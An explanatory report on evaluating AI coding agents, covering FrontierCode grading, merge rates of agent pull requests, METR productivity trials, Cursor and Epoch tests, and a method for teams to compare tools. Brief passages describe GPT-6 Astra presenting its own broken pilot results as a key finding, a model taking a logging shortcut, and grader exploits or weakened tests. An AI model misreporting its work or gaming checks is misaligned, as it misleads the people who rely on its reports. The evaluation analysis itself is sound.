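One task shows how strict a blocker can be. The agent has to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ project and use it for every warning. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to standard error. The user currently sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go to the file. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero even though it works.

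### How Cognition validated the grader

To find criteria that are too weak, each task's author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with bad code. Cognition's agent, Devin, looks for further exploits. To find criteria that are too strict, the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution and checks that it passes. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to confirm that the scores separate them. A senior contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task.

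These checks are more careful than those of most benchmarks and test for both kinds of grading error, but some have obvious limits. A test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code because the function isn't there, so that failure shows little about whether the test is useful. A language model that adapts tests to fit an agent's code might also change a test so that it no longer catches a real mistake.

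Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in accuracy, but they inconsistently describe it as a lower rate of false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than on SWE-Bench Pro in one place, and as fewer misclassifications of every kind than on "other leading benchmarks" in another. Either way, the comparison predates the repair of SWE-Bench Pro. They do not report the most important test, in which maintainers would review agents' changes blind and researchers would count how often the grader agrees with them.

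Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't easily run that test themselves. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page on the next version, labels the benchmark "Not enough info". According to the page, version 1.1 gives a score of zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use, and models run in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

### FrontierCode 2.0 and its scores

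Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps most of this method and raises the standard. Compared with version 1.1, it draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Many of the added criteria test thoroughness. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both.

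Scores fell for every model that Cognition ran on both versions. The table also includes two later results from Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2, reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
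| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The eight models that ran on both versions scored within 11 points of each other on the old one and are spread over 28 points on the new one. The new version therefore distinguishes models better, though it doesn't necessarily better predict what maintainers would merge. The models also ran at different effort settings, with Fable 5.2 at "Xhigh" and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. More effort doesn't always help, since Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum setting than at Xhigh, at an average cost of $44.70 per task.

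Cognition has an interest in the results because it sells coding agents and SWE-2 is its own model. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's 50.0% as within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's score, at a much lower price. Seven weeks later, Cognition published a harder version of the benchmark, on which SWE-2's score fell by more than half and its rank dropped from third to sixth among the eight models. This makes it unlikely that Cognition was shaping the benchmark to flatter its product.

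The fall is also only weak evidence that Cognition had trained SWE-2 to suit the old version, because Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained further to make SWE-2, fell by about the same amount. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. A subtler bias could remain, since Cognition chose the tasks and used Devin to help test the criteria.

### Merge rates in public repositories

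Agents now open pull requests in thousands of public projects, where maintainers decide whether to merge them. Many of the 2026 studies use the AIDev-pop dataset, which contains 33,596 agent-written pull requests from 2,807 repositories (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026, *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*). *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that projects had merged 71.5% of these pull requests, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open.

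That average mostly reflects OpenAI's Codex. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that Codex wrote 21,799 of the pull requests and that projects merged 82.6% of them, compared with 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for GitHub Copilot. Without Codex, the overall rate is about 51%.

Merge rates also depend on the kind of work. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. Bug fixes are the closest match to SWE-bench tasks, and their merge rates vary widely between agents. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports rates of 81.6% for Codex and 42.4% for Copilot.

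These rates are much higher than METR's, but they measure something else. METR's maintainers judged a first draft, whereas a pull request may change several times before a project merges it, and the person using the agent may have thrown away worse attempts before opening it. Half of the decisions on Codex's pull requests came in under an hour, possibly because the person who asked for the change often approved it as well. Closures unrelated to the code lower the rates, for instance when a project closes a pull request because someone else has already fixed the bug.

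Who submits the code also affects the decision. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that attributes of the submitter were the dominant influence on merging, for people and agents alike. A 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, cited by Qi and colleagues, similarly found that earlier contact with a project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

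Rankings of agents by merge probability are fragile. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate a merge probability of 84.3% for Claude and 73.5% for Codex, but it warns that agents work in different kinds of repository. Repositories that use Cursor, for example, have more stars on average, and popular projects may have stricter standards for accepting code.

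The best attempt to compare agents and people fairly is *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of code that configures servers and cloud services. It looked at agents whose involvement was not disclosed. Projects merged their pull requests 4.0 percentage points less often than people's in the same repository, after adjusting for the size and date of the change. Without these controls, the agents' merge rate was 8.5 points higher, at 87.4% of 27,842 pull requests compared with 78.9% of 199,343 for people.

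Even if agents have a lower merge rate than people in every project, their overall rate can be higher. Suppose a lenient project merges 95% of human changes and 91% of agents' changes, while a strict one merges 70% and 66%. If agents send 80% of their changes to the lenient project and people send 20% of theirs, the overall merge rate is 86% for agents and 75% for people.

The four-point deficit is a fairer comparison than any of the raw rates, but it covers only one kind of code. It also doesn't account for attempts that users discarded, or for any difference in difficulty between the work that agents and people took on within each project.

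### Whose standards should count

METR's merge rate understates what the agent is worth to some users. Someone who needs a script to rename a thousand files will run it once and never read it, so they won't care if a maintainer would reject it over naming conventions. Scikit-learn and pytest also have unusually demanding maintainers, because many other programs depend on these projects. A small company might accept code that those maintainers would send back.

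But even users with no interest in code may want a new feature in six months, and the person or agent who adds it will have to understand the existing code. In the `LOG_WARNING` case, the shortcut causes a problem only when someone changes the function. Many of the maintainers' other objections concern problems that affect the user directly, such as a patch that breaks another feature or fixes a bug in one place but leaves it in another.

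Maintainers can also accept code that isn't good enough for users. The 14 merged speedups that Qi and colleagues found had changed a program's behaviour had all passed review. The same paper cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge was a poor guide to the quality of the code afterwards. Cognition audited tasks for FrontierCode 2.0 and often found mishandled edge cases in fixes that projects had merged, and in one case a security vulnerability. Cognition's reference solution now differs from the original in 80% of the tasks.

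Maintainers' acceptance is a good standard for code that a team will keep and extend, but a poor one for disposable code. METR notes that the standard may shift as agents write and review more of the code. Because readers' needs differ, an evaluator should report separately how many of the changes that pass the tests work without breaking anything, and how many of those a maintainer would merge. FrontierCode's single score doesn't show this difference, because a blocking style problem reduces a task's score to zero just as a crash does.

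A company choosing an agent can test the candidates against its own standard. It can mix 50 passing changes from each agent with 50 human changes it merged in the past, and ask its developers to review them all without knowing the source. With samples of that size, a 30-point difference in acceptance rates between agents would be clear, but a 10-point difference could easily be chance. The reviewers should record why they reject a change and whether they would accept it after a quick revision, which METR's agents had no chance to make.

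## Measuring what users gain

A maintainer's approval shows that a change is good enough to keep, but not that the agent saved anyone time. Someone still has to write the request, read the result and fix it, which can take longer than writing the code by hand. Evaluators have four main ways to measure the gain.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial with developers | How much AI changes the time a task takes | People and tasks that stay out of the trial; models released since |
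| Usage data from a coding product | How a change of model or feature affects many users' behaviour | Whether the work was correct, and how long it would have taken without AI |
| Expert grading of real assignments | Whether the work meets a professional standard | The help a user would give, and the time needed to repair a near miss |
| A team's own tasks | Which tool suits that team's code | Other teams' needs, and small differences between tools |

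### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which was run for METR. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large projects into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI on each task, so the developers could not save AI for easy tasks.

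The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After finishing, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

These results describe tools from the first half of 2025 and people who already knew their projects well, so they are a poor guide to how much current agents help newcomers to a codebase. They do show that developers could work more slowly with AI even when models had moderately high benchmark scores. METR notes that the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks by themselves. The trial also gives good reason to distrust any survey that asks developers how much time AI saves them.

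### The follow-up and its missing tasks

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) published the results the following February.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
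| 47 new developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

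Withholding tasks that AI speeds up can make a trial understate the time saved. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time on 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds 20 of the 40, only 20 of the remaining 80 tasks benefit, and the measured saving falls to 12.5%.

Other problems affected the measurements. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. One person finished none of the tasks on which METR had banned AI.

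METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers had most reason to withhold those tasks from the trial, so the higher estimate supports METR's view that the trial understated the gain. TFD also estimated a 25% speedup for the developer who benefited most, but the highest of many noisy estimates is usually partly due to luck.

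No simple change to the design solves the problem. METR could assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks. But even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to include, but the tasks would be less like their real work. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay.

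### Usage data from coding products

A company that sells a coding tool can observe far more work than any trial covers. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes how Cursor combines an internal benchmark, CursorBench, with experiments on live traffic. In one experiment, Cursor removed the agent's semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning instead of exact wording. The comparison showed that the tool mattered most for tasks such as answering questions about large codebases.

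In its experiments, Cursor tracks several signals about how users interact with the agent and the quality of its output, and checks whether they move consistently. The experiments can catch a change to the agent that scores well with an automated grader but makes the product worse to use. The signals are still only proxies for value, since a user may accept code and discover a bug in it a month later. The 2025 trial also showed that people can feel faster while working more slowly.

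Activity counts are weaker evidence. METR cites an estimate that Claude Code writes about 4% of GitHub commits, which shows wide adoption. But commits and lines of code can increase without more work getting done, because agents may write longer code or split a task into smaller pieces.

### Expert grading of real assignments

Another approach is to give an agent work that an organisation needs and grade the result as if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models in the title, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

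Epoch had published an earlier round in October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

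*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, each meeting 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or returned their work on every task.

A mostly complete task can still be a failure. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. That conclusion would have misled a reader who didn't check the experiment's setup.

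The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are too few to rank similar models, and most are not software engineering. They are better evidence that a model can lead a benchmark index without being able to replace an employee.

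People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes a larger benchmark from the freelance marketplace Upwork. It uses 322 paid jobs that people had already completed to the client's satisfaction. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job and marked the critical ones, which work much like FrontierCode's blockers. Neither Upwork's criteria nor Epoch's measure how long a person would need to fix the result.

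### How closely scores follow usefulness

Large differences in benchmark scores do provide useful information. METR's maintainer study is one of the few to measure several models by both tests and maintainers' merge decisions. On its 95 tasks, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 30 for the oldest model to 63 for the newest, and maintainers' merge rates also rose. In Epoch's October round, the leading closed models did well on defined tasks such as coding, while open-weight models struggled even on these.

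A one-shot score can also understate a model's value, because a user can clarify the request, point out a mistake and ask for another attempt. If an agent's first draft has only one fault, which takes five minutes to fix, the draft may be worth having even though a benchmark would score it as zero. METR says its results do not mean that benchmarks are uninformative, and advises forecasters to treat them as one piece of evidence.

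The strength of the relation is uncertain. METR's comparison covers only five models, so even a correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with no relation. Jain reports that CursorBench rankings follow Cursor's live metrics more closely than public benchmarks do, but gives no correlation and doesn't state how many models the comparison includes.

Cursor's explanation for the difference is plausible. Cursor traces committed code back to the request that produced it, so each task pairs a developer's own words with the code the team kept. The requests are short and often vague. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at Cursor, describes one task that consists of an error trace and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong module, which tests whether the agent challenges the mistake. Schmidt's team built the benchmark after noticing that public scores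 no longer matched developers' reactions to new models. Jain adds that on public benchmarks, Anthropic's small Haiku model can match or beat GPT-5.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, led on CursorBench at default settings but came third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Composer may suit Cursor's users especially well, or Cursor may have tuned it towards the kind of task that CursorBench contains. Outsiders can't tell which without access to the benchmark's tasks and Cursor's live metrics.

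Small differences near the top are much less informative. These results come from Cursor's leaderboard for CursorBench 4.1:

| Model and effort setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (extra high) | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 61.5% | $8.52 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 60.4% | $7.22 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (extra high) | 58.8% | $17.84 |
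| Gemini 4 Neon (medium) | 57.7% | $3.07 |

A score near 60% on a benchmark of 500 tasks has a margin of error of about four points in either direction due to chance. Most of the gaps in the table are smaller than that, while the costs differ by a factor of up to 16.

The models' ranking also depends on the benchmark. Fable 5.2 at extra high effort scores 1.6 points below Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort on CursorBench, but at the same settings it scores eight points higher on FrontierCode 2.0. A buyer who saw only one of these results could reasonably choose either model, depending on which benchmark it came from.

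A lead on a general index may not extend to programming either. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their 206 specialist tasks but judged it bad at software engineering.

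How much users gain also depends on how difficult their work is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that Fable 5.2 is not much better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage appears on difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one writer's opinion, but it fits a common pattern in which two models both handle routine requests and differ only on hard ones. A team with mostly routine work may gain little from the higher-scoring model.

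### Choosing a tool with your own tasks

A team that has narrowed the choice to two or three tools can compare them directly:

1. Collect recent tasks. Draw them at random from finished work, keep the developers' original wording, and start each tool from the code as it stood before the change, with the later commits out of reach.
2. Fix the rules before any tool runs. Write down the versions, effort settings, spending limit and number of attempts, how many follow-up messages a developer may send, and what makes a change acceptable.
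3. Review blind. Have the code's usual reviewers accept or reject each change without knowing which tool wrote it.
4. Count all the human time. Time how long people spend writing requests, reviewing changes and repairing them. If a change is beyond repair, add the time needed to do the task by hand. Use a timer, since developers' estimates can be badly wrong.
5. Compare the tools task by task, on both acceptance and total time, and include the price.

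Step 4 can reverse the result of step 3. A tool that produces fewer acceptable changes may still save more time if its mistakes are obvious and quick to fix.

A team comparing two tools also has to assign some tasks at random to developers working without AI if it wants to know whether either tool is better than none. It must choose the tasks before anyone knows the assignment. Otherwise developers may hold back the tasks they least want to do without AI, as they did in METR's trial. It also helps to repeat the test when new models appear, as Epoch AI suggests for anyone testing AI on their own job.

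The last check is whether there are enough tasks. Suppose reviewers accept tool A's changes on 39 of 60 tasks and tool B's on 33, giving A a lead of 10 percentage points. The tools have the same result on 42 tasks, so the comparison depends on the other 18. Reviewers accept only A's change on 12 of these and only B's on 6. If the tools were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time.

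For a comparison of this kind, the number of tasks needed is roughly

8*D* / *d*²

where *D* is the share of tasks on which the tools' results differ and *d* is the difference in acceptance rates that the team wants to detect. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Here *D* is 18 ÷ 60, or 0.3, and *d* is 0.1, so the team needs about 240 tasks. A 20-point difference would need only about 60, but a 5-point difference would need 960. A team that can't collect 240 tasks should treat these two tools as tied on acceptance and choose by price and total human time, unless those differences are also small enough to be chance.
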